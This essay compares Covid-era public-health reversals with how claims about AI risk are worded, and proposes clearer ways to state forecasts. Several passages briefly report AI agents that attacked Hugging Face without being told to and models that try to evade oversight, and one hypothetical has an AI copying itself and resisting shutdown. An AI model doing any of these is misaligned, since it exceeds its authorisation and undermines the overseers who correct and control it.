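On 29 February 2020 the American surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told people on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks were "NOT effective in preventing general public from catching #Coronavirus", as 10News reported, and that a shortage would put health workers and their communities at risk. A reader could reasonably wonder why nurses needed masks if they didn't protect the public. Adams didn't explain that nurses work close to infected patients all day and know how to fit a mask.

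On 8 March Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, told CBS, "There's no reason to be walking around with a mask." *Outdated Fauci Video on Face Masks Shared Out of Context* (2020), a fact check, quotes more of the exchange. Fauci said that a mask might block a droplet but did not protect people as well as they imagined, that wearers kept touching their faces, and that he wasn't against anyone wearing one. When the interviewer asked whether mask-wearing could cause a shortage, he answered, "Exactly, that's the point."

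On 3 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reversed its advice and recommended cloth face coverings in public, because recent studies had shown that people without symptoms could spread the virus. In June Fauci attributed the early advice mainly to the shortage. According to The Hill's *Fauci*, he said that protective equipment had been "in very short supply" and that "masks work".

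The evidence didn't justify Adams's claim that masks were "NOT effective". Even in June, as The Salt Lake Tribune (2020) pointed out, no large randomised trial had tested mask-wearing by the general public in a pandemic, though laboratory studies showed that masks blocked droplets and some observational studies found benefits. Adams treated a lack of proof that masks worked as proof that they didn't. He could have said that nobody knew how much a mask would help, that hospitals were running out of masks, and that the public should leave the supply to them.

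Some critics call the early advice a lie told to protect supplies, but both men openly mentioned the shortage in the same statements that critics quote. The CDC's reason for changing its advice, that people without symptoms could infect others, was also largely separate from whether a mask protects its wearer. Still, Fauci's June account suggests that supply concerns influenced the March advice more than his audience could tell. People who noticed this had some reason to wonder how far the next piece of advice was based on health.

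CBS News' *March 2020* (2020) has a dated note at the top about the new advice. In May, however, Facebook pages were also sharing the old interview with no date, as if Fauci still opposed masks.

### "NOT airborne"

The director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) said at a press conference on 11 February 2020 that the new coronavirus was airborne. *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game* reports that he soon corrected himself and apologised for using "the military word". On 28 March the WHO tweeted, "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It added that the virus spread mainly through droplets from coughing, sneezing or speaking.

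In infection control, "airborne" describes only diseases such as measles that spread in fine particles hanging in the air. Most people would take it to mean anything you can catch through the air, including from cough droplets. The public would therefore have read the tweet as a broader denial than specialists did.

The WHO was also too certain in saying that COVID-19 spread mainly through droplets. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, accepts in Sandman (2022), *Why Did It Take the World Health Organization So Long*, that most of the experts the WHO listened to believed this. But he says there were grounds for uncertainty, and he would have preferred a sentence beginning "So far, most experts tentatively believe". The mistake mattered in practice because keeping a distance and wearing cloth masks protect against droplets, but people also need ventilation and better masks against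 fine particles.

The WHO posted the tweet during a global shortage of protective equipment, when some countries were using hazmat suits to inspect outbreaks. Sandman suspects that the WHO also wanted to avoid panic and a reputation for alarmism. He infers this from the agency's situation, and his simpler explanation, that it repeated a mistaken consensus, could account for much of what happened.

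Sandman also criticises agencies because, when they change their minds, they often revise a web page without telling readers. His colleague and wife, Jody Lanard, drafted six guidelines on outbreak communication for the WHO in 2005. Member states adopted five and rejected the one that asked agencies to acknowledge mistakes and apologise for them.

### Vaccinated people

On 29 March 2021, CDC director Rochelle Walensky spoke of her recurring feeling of "impending doom" (Ponnuru 2021). Later that day she told MSNBC that CDC data suggested "vaccinated people do not carry the virus, don't get sick".

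The data came from Thompson, Burgess and colleagues (2021), in *Interim Estimates of Vaccine Effectiveness of BNT162b2 and mRNA-1273 COVID-19 Vaccines*. They tested 3,950 health workers and other frontline staff weekly for 13 weeks. There were 161 infections among unvaccinated participants and three among those at least two weeks past their second dose. The researchers estimated that two doses prevented 90% of infections, with a confidence interval of 68% to 97%. The result was excellent, but three infections are enough to refute "do not carry", and the study didn't measure whether infected participants passed the virus on.

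Three days later a CDC spokesperson said that Walensky "spoke broadly" and that the evidence on transmission wasn't clear. Fortune (2021) had concluded from the study that vaccinated people without symptoms were "highly unlikely" to transmit the virus. The next day a second article in Fortune (2021) called Walensky's statement largely accurate and said that vaccinated people were "100% protected" from severe disease and death. By mid-July the CDC had recorded 5,189 hospitalisations and 1,063 deaths among more than 159 million fully vaccinated people (Sherman, 2021, *Joe Biden exaggerates efficacy of COVID-19 vaccines*), so the risks were tiny but not zero.

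Walensky made the claim again in May. KION's *Four times Walensky’s comments were out of step with CDC guidance*, a reprinted CNN fact check, quotes her telling senators that a vaccinated person who became infected "can't give it to anyone else". The CDC's website still said only that vaccines reduced the risk. She mentioned new data, but the agency did not answer CNN's request for clarification, so outsiders could not tell whether she had new evidence or was just repeating the old claim.

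On 21 July President Joe Biden told a televised audience, "You're not going to get COVID if you have these vaccinations." When Sherman checked this for PolitiFact, the White House defended the statement by pointing to other remarks from the same evening, including the more modest but still slightly exaggerated claim that vaccinated people would not end up in hospital or die.

By then an outbreak was under way in Provincetown, a Massachusetts resort. Brown, Vostok and colleagues (2021), in *Outbreak of SARS-CoV-2 Infections, Including COVID-19 Vaccine Breakthrough Infections*, counted 469 cases, 74% of them in fully vaccinated people. *Transmission from vaccinated individuals in a large SARS-CoV-2 Delta variant outbreak* reports that the outbreak contributed to the CDC's decision to advise vaccinated people to wear masks indoors again. Delta spread more easily than earlier variants, so the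 facts had partly changed. But Walensky's claim had already gone beyond the evidence in March, before Delta was common in the United States.

The 74% could also mislead in the other direction, by suggesting that the vaccines did nothing, because 69% of eligible people across Massachusetts had been vaccinated. Visitors to Provincetown may have been vaccinated at a higher rate. If 90% of them were vaccinated, the same count implies that vaccination prevented about 68% of infections, and if 95% were, about 85%.

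Walensky and Biden both wanted people to get vaccinated, which gave them a reason to simplify. That doesn't show they knew they were overstating the evidence.

### The herd-immunity threshold

A population has herd immunity when so many people are immune that the disease can't keep spreading. If each infected person would infect *R* others in a population without immunity, the share that must be immune is 1 − 1/*R*. Early data from China and Italy suggested an *R* of about 3, which puts the threshold at about two-thirds. Fauci's public estimate of the threshold started near that figure and rose during 2020.

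| When | Fauci's figure | The *R* it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the pandemic | 60–70% | 2.5–3.3 |
| About November 2020 | 70–75% | 3.3–4 |
| Mid-December 2020 | 75–85% | 4–6.7 |
| What he then told the New York Times he believed | 70–90% | 3.3–10 |

In a New York Times article reprinted by Deccan Herald, Anthony Fauci explained that he had raised his public estimate of the herd immunity threshold partly because of new science and partly because he felt the country was ready to hear what he really thought. When polls showed only about half of Americans willing to take a vaccine, he said 70% to 75%. When willingness rose to 60% or more, he thought, "I can nudge this up a bit". He believed the threshold might be close to 90%, but did not want to say so publicly because it might discourage people.

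Raising the estimate was scientifically reasonable. Other epidemiologists agreed that the early range was too low, though Marc Lipsitch of Harvard called the higher figures a "guesstimate", and the CDC's website said that experts did not know. Fauci left out his own upper estimate and how unsure he was. In experiments, giving a numerical range reduced trust in the speaker only a little, so he could probably have said "between 70% and 90%, and nobody knows" without losing much trust.

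Anthony Fauci based his public estimates of the herd immunity threshold on both the science and polls about vaccination, so listeners could not tell which had changed the number. Critics who treat the episode as proof that he lied about everything go too far, since he volunteered the explanation in an interview and gave his full range of estimates there.

### "Just the flu"

People who played the virus down made bolder errors. On 9 March 2020, the day after Fauci's mask interview, President Trump tweeted that flu had killed 37,000 Americans the year before and that the coronavirus had so far killed 22, adding "Think about that!" He was comparing a full year of flu deaths with the first weeks of an epidemic. If deaths double every three days, 22 become 37,000 in about 32 days. American Covid deaths passed 37,000 in the third week of April, roughly 40 days after the tweet.

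Scientists had also compared Covid-19 to flu, but more carefully. On 28 February, Fauci and two colleagues wrote in the New England Journal of Medicine that its consequences might ultimately resemble those of a severe flu season or the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968. By 11 March he was telling Congress that the disease was about ten times as deadly as seasonal flu.

Trump gave up the comparison to flu on 31 March, saying, "It's not the flu. It's vicious." The same day, his advisers projected between 100,000 and 240,000 deaths. In April he spoke of 50,000 or 60,000, and in early May of up to 100,000. The United States passed 100,000 deaths before the end of May and reached about 350,000 by the end of the year.

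Trump knew more than he told the public. On 7 February he told the journalist Bob Woodward in a recorded interview that the virus was deadlier than "even your strenuous flus". In March he told Woodward that he liked playing it down because he didn't want to create a panic. Fauci had given figures within the range he believed, whereas Trump publicly suggested a comparison with flu that he had privately rejected a month earlier.

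Other dismissals came from academics. The legal scholar Richard Epstein estimated in mid-March that about 500 Americans would die, and later raised the figure to 5,000. Deaths passed that number in early April. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis was more careful, writing that about 10,000 Americans would die if 1% of the population caught the virus and 0.3% of those infected died. Anyone who repeated the 10,000 figure without those two conditions presented an illustration as a forecast.

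### Trust and party

The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. In April 2020, 87% had at least a fair amount, about the same as before the pandemic. By October 2023 the figure had fallen to 73%, and it has stayed at around three-quarters since.

The fall in the average was concentrated among Republicans and those who lean towards them, whose confidence dropped from 85% to 61%. Confidence among Democrats fell only from 91% to 86%. Republicans recovered slightly, to 66%, in 2024. If the reversals alone had caused the decline, both parties should have lost similar amounts of confidence, because the same officials had misinformed them both. Another possible explanation is the influence of party leaders. Trump attacked Fauci, and wearing a mask became a sign of political loyalty.

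The reversals may still have mattered. WNYC's *Fauci* reports that Fauci thought the mixed messages about masks had an effect, and the CNN fact check suggests that confusion over Walensky's remarks might help explain low confidence in the CDC. Republicans may also have heard more about the reversals, or resented the rules more, and a poll can't separate these causes.

Trust in the CDC changed again after Robert F. Kennedy Jr, a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. Surveys by the health research organisation KFF found that by the following winter only about half of Americans trusted the agency for reliable information about vaccines, after a steep fall among Democrats. The mistakes of 2020 and 2021 can hardly explain that fall, which suggests that many people judge a health agency partly by who runs it.

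### When people heed a warning

In the 1990s many computers stored years as two digits, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent perhaps $300 billion fixing this problem, known as Y2K. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the warnings had been false.

Either the Y2K repairs worked or the danger had been small. Sceptics point out that Italy, South Korea and Russia prepared less than the United States and had no disasters. Defenders of the spending reply that those countries depended less on old custom-built software and benefited from repairs made elsewhere. Some systems did fail. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, and the American government lost data from spy satellites for a few days. The modest claim that unrepaired computers would make errors was right.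 Nothing that happened supports the sweeping claim that civilisation would break down, though successful repairs would have hidden some of the evidence for it.

Sandman describes the two decades before Covid as partly a history of pandemic false alarms, including SARS in 2003. But he says health workers could control SARS by conventional methods, so there may have been no pandemic because the warning worked.

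The 2009 swine flu was mild in most people, and vaccines reached many countries too late to explain why. In May of that year the WHO removed from its website a description of flu pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", and in June it declared a pandemic. Specialists use "pandemic" to describe how widely a disease has spread, but the public tends to think it also means the disease is severe. Within a year European politicians were accusing the WHO of promoting a "fake pandemic" to help drug companies sell vaccines.

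In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe criticised the WHO for causing unjustified fear and wasting public money during the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. A review committee convened by the WHO reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of malfeasance, though it faulted the agency's confusing definitions and its handling of conflicts of interest. Calling the pandemic "fake" was also an exaggeration, since researchers later estimated that the virus killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year.

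Sandman thinks the accusation contributed to the WHO's mistakes about Covid. Determined not to seem alarmist again, its officials "fell into the over-reassurance trap instead". NASA had retreated similarly after the 1992 ozone warning.

### Covid distrust and AI

On 16 September 2026, eight days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the conservative site Hot Air published *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID* (Strom, 2026). Strom saw circumstantial evidence that people had planned the alarm in advance, but conceded that "there is no direct proof". He reproduced a post that called the coverage one of the largest psychological operations since Covid. Another post predicted that, after Covid, it would be hard to persuade people to let a worldwide elite control the technology.

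Five hours later Hot Air published a follow-up, Strom (2026), *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*. Strom now called the warnings "the COVID playbook", arguing that frightened people are easy to manipulate, and introduced his next point with "Now that you recognize the PsyOp". He had said that morning that he couldn't prove this claim, but he now treated it as something his readers knew.

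Strom also wrote that the Hugging Face attack was a case of AI "doing what it was told to do", but METR found that the agents had attacked without being told to. In the follow-up, though, Strom says that a hostile country with a good model is reason enough to be "very worried", and he warns about other AI risks, including fraud, layoffs and control of information.

The comparison with Covid can also be little more than a label. In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) argues that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI because it is a tool with different uses in different industries. Readers can judge this argument without having a view on the pandemic.

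In these articles, commentators use distrust left over from Covid to argue against warnings about AI. No survey has measured how many of their readers doubt the warnings for that reason, and people who distrust scientists, Democrats or technology companies might have doubted them anyway. Most of the people giving the warnings are also not the officials who made the mistakes in 2020 and 2021.

In all four reversals, officials had been too reassuring. They told people that they didn't need masks, that the virus wasn't airborne, that vaccinated people couldn't carry it, and that herd immunity was closer than Fauci believed. Strom concludes from Covid that officials frighten people to control them. Officials did sometimes encourage precautions on thin evidence. Sandman says that they were reluctant to discourage people from worrying about contaminated surfaces, although there was virtually no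 evidence that these spread the virus much. But someone who applies the four reversals to AI has at least as much reason to question a company's assurance that its model is safe as a researcher's warning that it isn't.

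## Clearer ways to state a claim about AI risk

Fauci's figures for herd immunity would have misled fewer people if he had given his whole range and kept the vaccination polls out of it. People who speak about AI can avoid the same trouble by naming five things: the outcome, its likelihood, the period, the conditions and the kind of evidence. Here is an invented example:

> "I think there is about a 5% chance that AI systems will permanently take control from people by 2040, if companies keep making them more capable without better safeguards. This is my own judgement, based on laboratory tests and a few real incidents, because there is no record of anything like this happening."

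It takes less than half a minute to say.

### Outcome, period and conditions

The best evidence that the outcome and the period matter comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in spring 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

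The researchers also asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, which included AI halving the population or making human life very unhappy. The two groups' medians for that question were 40% and 30%. Depending on the question cited, a journalist could accurately report that the groups disagreed enormously or that they nearly agreed. Because the second question changed both the outcome and the period, nobody can tell which change did more to narrow the gap, but the result strongly supports naming both in any claim. It doesn't show that audiences will remember them, and the Axios summary of Coxon's warning mixed up the periods within a day.

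The case for naming the conditions behind a claim is mainly logical. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for people to lose control of AI: the systems would need abilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and deployment where they had the access to do harm. Anyone who says only that "AI could escape our control" leaves listeners to guess how many of these conditions they assume.

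### Likelihood and the evidence behind it

Putting a number beside a word such as "unlikely" is the best supported of these rules, because Budescu's experiments found that it helped readers in many countries. But the way the number is framed can change how it sounds. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that a 10% chance that something will happen sounds worse than a 90% chance that it won't, and recommends the first wording because the second may encourage people to take risks. That advice is meant to steer the audience, so a speaker who wants to inform people can give both figures in one sentence instead.

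In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, of the Forecasting Research Institute, said that people in policy debates assume these risks are big enough to matter, but that it is very hard to find people who state the belief they are starting from.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability is the wrong tool. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one face has a star, so the probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6. At least two faces are blank, so it could be as high as 4/6. The faces you have seen suggest a probability of 1/3. Lohn proposes that experts split their estimates into certainty that an event will happen, certainty that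 it won't, and ignorance, with the three adding up to one. The probability is then the first figure divided by the sum of the first two.

| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Don't know | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/3 |
| An expert with firm evidence | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% |
| An expert with almost none | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% |

Both experts would tell a newspaper "25%", though the second admits to knowing almost nothing, so it is worth asking for more than a probability. The technical terms for that extra information can mislead, however. Lohn calls the first column "Belief" and one minus the second "Plausibility", and he likes that people already know these words. But for the expert who knows almost nothing, catastrophe has a Plausibility of 0.997, which most people would hear as near certainty. LaCroix and colleagues warn against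 this kind of redefinition. Lohn avoids the problem when he asks in plain words how strong the evidence is for an outcome, and how strong the evidence is against it.

### The wording of the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. Bengio chairs it, more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, and its contributors include Hinton, Narayanan and Kapoor. Bengio and colleagues are good at saying what kind of evidence they have. They call it "uneven" and explain that harms from AI-generated media already have solid empirical support, while claims about future systems rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They also make clear that by loss of control they mean cases where regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly, not the unwanted behaviour that people already see.

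They are less clear about likelihood. They write that expert opinion on loss of control "varies greatly", with some experts calling it implausible and others thinking it likely enough to deserve attention. That description would fit estimates ranging from 1% to 5% or from zero to 90%. They also describe four futures for AI up to 2030, from stagnation to systems that match people at most mental work, and call all four plausible. They are much more informative when they give numbers. In a pilot study they cite, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance of six years of AI progress happening in two, and superforecasters gave 8%. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% if AI systems beat human researchers on month-long projects.

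The wording also became outdated quickly. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, and wrote that "current agents reliably fail on longer tasks" and that models which try to evade oversight usually fail in basic ways or get caught. In the first future, progress stops after 2025 and AI systems can still do only tasks that take people hours. By June 2026, METR was reporting agents that could complete some tasks that take people several weeks, and in July hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The judgement that current systems could not cause a permanent loss of control may still be right, but anyone who repeats it should give its date.

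### What would change the speaker's mind

Speakers can make their claims checkable by naming an observation that would change their estimate. Suppose a campaigner puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%, but would raise it to 40% if an AI system copied itself onto outside computers and resisted shutdown before 2030. If she gives that event a 20% chance, her estimate should fall to about 21% if it doesn't happen, because her two possible later estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average 25% (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 21.25 = 25). She would contradict herself if she said that the absence of such an event was no evidence at all. The same arithmetic applies to a sceptic who says that the event would raise his estimate.

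The logical case for the rule is therefore strong, but its effect in practice was small. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their two groups to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would shift their views most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Eight weeks of discussion also changed the estimates little. The sceptics went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried people who lowered their estimates credited politicians' new attention to AI.

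The exercise was better at showing why the groups disagreed. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them, while progress in alignment research mattered more to the worried group. The July attack was roughly the kind of demonstration the sceptics had in mind, and asking the same people again would show whether it has persuaded them. The percentages are weak evidence about experts in general, because there were only 22 participants and the worried group was recruited partly through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy.

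The institute has since worked on forecasts that can be checked sooner. In one survey, which Bengio and colleagues quote, the median forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030. Such forecasts can show whose judgement is reliable on similar questions, but they are much less informative about extinction.

### Two camps write down what they share

At a workshop in July 2025, members of the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find hardly any. The resulting Asterisk article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists eleven agreements and follows several of these rules. It defines "strong AGI" as systems that can learn, adapt, act alone and cooperate at least as well as top humans. In a footnote, the *AI 2027* team acknowledges that its median dates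 for strong AGI had moved from 2028 to 2030, from 2031 to 2035, and from 2031 to 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, accept that strong AGI within a decade would refute their view. The *AI 2027* team thinks strong AGI will more likely than not arrive in that time, so both sides have accepted the same test.

The statement also makes a claim in a heading that it weakens in the text. The heading predicts that most existing benchmarks "will likely saturate soon", meaning that AI systems will match expert humans on them. The more concrete version in the text is only that this is "possible" by 2027 or 2028, which no outcome could refute. The statement also predicts that in early 2029 AI will still be unable to "independently discover new science". Within a year Anthropic had announced its breakthrough in mathematics, and the prediction now holds only if "independently"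 or "science" has a narrow meaning that the statement does not give.

The authors present all their forecasts before they discuss policy. They support independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and keeping AI away from critical systems, whichever forecast turns out to be right. One of the sceptics in the forecasting project similarly saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that AI kills most of humanity. These cases are good evidence that people can want the same policy for different reasons, so rejecting a forecast is not in itself a reason to reject the policy that came with it.

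Institutions can have different people present the evidence and recommend action. The United Nations' scientific panel had a mandate to inform policy without prescribing it when it wrote the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). At the report's launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "do not wait" (UN News, 2026), which was clearly a politician's advice.

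### Answering opponents and correcting allies

People who seem to disagree about AI may not be contradicting each other. Koçak and colleagues compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions from Lex Fridman's podcast guests. One person could not hold both conclusions in 82% of the pairs about existential risk, but the figure was 37% for jobs and 26% for relationships. About three-quarters of the guests' conclusions also depended on at least one unstated premise. These rough figures are decent evidence for restating an opponent's claim, along with its missing premise, and asking if that is what they meant before answering.

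A joint study may not persuade a critic. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had run joint studies with their critics whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Several thought they had learned when each side's theory holds.

There is less evidence for correcting allies. Kreps and Kriner's Covid experiments suggest that criticism from a speaker's own camp carries extra weight, and Bengio's note to von Wendt about the Munk debate shows how little effort a correction can take. But an ally may resent being corrected, and opponents may quote the correction as an admission. Speakers should also correct allies who understate the risk. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises the concern that researchers may not feel comfortable giving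 their honest views on AI's dangers. A researcher who privately thinks the risk is 10% misleads people by calling it "non-zero".

### Four sentences rewritten

The first of these four claims comes from the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). The second opens a proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for an international agreement to halt dangerous AI development. The third is Andreessen's. The fourth is Narayanan and Kapoor's sentence about recursive self-improvement, which the joint statement quotes.

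| The claim as made | A fuller version |
|---|---|
| If researchers can't reliably stop models "going rogue", "the essential systems that keep our society running" are at risk. | "In July, AI agents taking a security test hacked a real company without being told to, and nobody can yet reliably prevent this. Such agents might one day disrupt hospitals or power supplies. We don't know how likely that is." |
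| Many experts argue that building superintelligence too early "poses catastrophic risks, including the risk of human extinction". | "In a 2023 survey, 51% of AI researchers asked about losing control of advanced AI saw at least a 10% chance that it would cause extinction or similar disempowerment. A broader question gave a median of 5%. We think that justifies a halt." |
| "AI will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it." | "I think AI is very unlikely to destroy the world, because people own and control it. I have no figure for the risk. I also expect AI to help cure diseases, so delay has a cost." |
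| We don't think self-improving AI will lead to superintelligence, because the outside bottlenecks "cannot be overcome by improving their technical design". | "We expect self-improving AI to be held back by the need for real-world testing and use, as earlier technologies were. We therefore don't expect superintelligence within ten years. If AI does start to improve itself, we are more likely to be wrong." |

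The legislators' new version separates what happened from what they fear, so a sceptic can no longer dismiss all of it as speculation. But it is less forceful than "going rogue", and it ends with a bare admission of ignorance, the form of uncertainty that reduced trust in speakers the most in van der Bles's experiments. The legislators would do better to ask forecasters for a range.

The rewritten treaty proposal adds a source and a number and states the policy in a separate sentence. But the survey question set no time limit and covered only loss of control, so the rewrite omits the dangers of war and misuse that Scher and colleagues also list. It also includes the less alarming median, because omitting it would repeat Tegmark's selective quotation.

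The clearer wording is less catchy than Andreessen's slogan, but it gives readers a premise they can test. The attack on Hugging Face counts heavily against that premise, because OpenAI owned those agents and did not control what they did. Readers can also see that Andreessen has offered no estimate of the risk, a gap hidden by the words "will not."

Narayanan and Kapoor give up the least when their claim is rewritten, because they conceded in the same passage that their thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if self-improvement arrived. The rewrite turns "cannot" into a forecast with a date. It is still too vague, because "don't expect" could mean a 2% or a 40% chance, and only they can supply the number.

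### Are concrete harms clearer or only more persuasive?

Some campaigners think warnings about extinction are the wrong message. *From catastrophic to concrete*, which the Centre for Future Generations wrote with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, argues that such warnings have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and are bad at imagining exponential growth. In message tests with 1,063 people, risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk came last in every demographic group.

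Claims about concrete harms can be clearer. A parent can picture a chatbot encouraging a troubled teenager, and researchers can count cases. But the test measured readiness to act, and a message can make people ready to act even if they misunderstand it. "AI is coming for your job" refers to a nearby harm but gives no likelihood, date or occupation. The study's conclusion that its strategy "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change" also goes well beyond what a test of messages can show.

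The authors hope that concern about everyday harms will create "policy demand" for structural measures against AI's risks. That is fair if the measures address the harms people were worried about. Independent audits, for example, could protect children and also catch a model that evades oversight. But if campaigners recruit parents with stories about chatbots and then present the parents' signatures as support for a global ban on superintelligence, they are using a modest claim to collect support for a sweeping one. They can avoid this by telling parents about the ban before asking them to sign.

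### Urgency and precision

Campaigners have a serious objection to all this. Politicians have dozens of problems to deal with and can easily postpone one that is presented with many qualifications. The campaigners argue that losing some credibility is justified if disaster may be only a few years away. Some evidence supports them. After an evening with Soares, who is close to certain of his conclusion, 96% of the respondents in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* agreed that existential risk from AI should be a global priority, though that audience was already worried. Kreps and Kriner found that playing down uncertainty could win support for a while.

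People can call for urgent action on AI without claiming that disaster is likely. Price wants scientific academies and journals to remind both sides that a disaster this large deserves attention even at low odds. Some of the sceptical forecasters agreed, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". A campaigner can therefore say, "I put the chance at 2%, and I want the government to act this year," which makes both her forecast and her demand clear.

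The events of September 2026 support this. Hubinger's sentence followed several of these rules and still frightened more people than most slogans do, and Darren Jones cited his comments in calling for a treaty. But this is only one case, and his number shocked people because it was high. A campaigner whose honest estimate is one in 10,000 will get less attention than one who says that everyone will die. She could win more support by exaggerating, but politicians would then be using false information to weigh AI against other problems, and she may need them to believe her again.

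### For journalists and readers

A journalist who reports a warning or a reassurance can keep most of its meaning in a sentence or two:

- Keep the speaker's verb. "Believes", "warns" and "predicts" are different claims.
- Say whose estimate it is, and give the outcome and the period with the number.
- Ask Lohn's two questions, about the evidence for the outcome and the evidence against it.
- Ask dismissive speakers for a number as well. "Very unlikely" needs one as much as "a high risk" does.
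- Put the uncertainty near the top. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) had "deeply uncertain" in its first sentence.

Readers have less time and can't interview anyone, but they can check whether an alarming or comforting claim includes a date and a probability. If it has neither, they can treat it as an expression of feeling until somebody supplies them. If a speaker retreats to a milder claim under questioning, it helps to look up what the speaker told supporters before and afterwards. If a headline and the quotation beneath it disagree, the quotation is usually more reliable.
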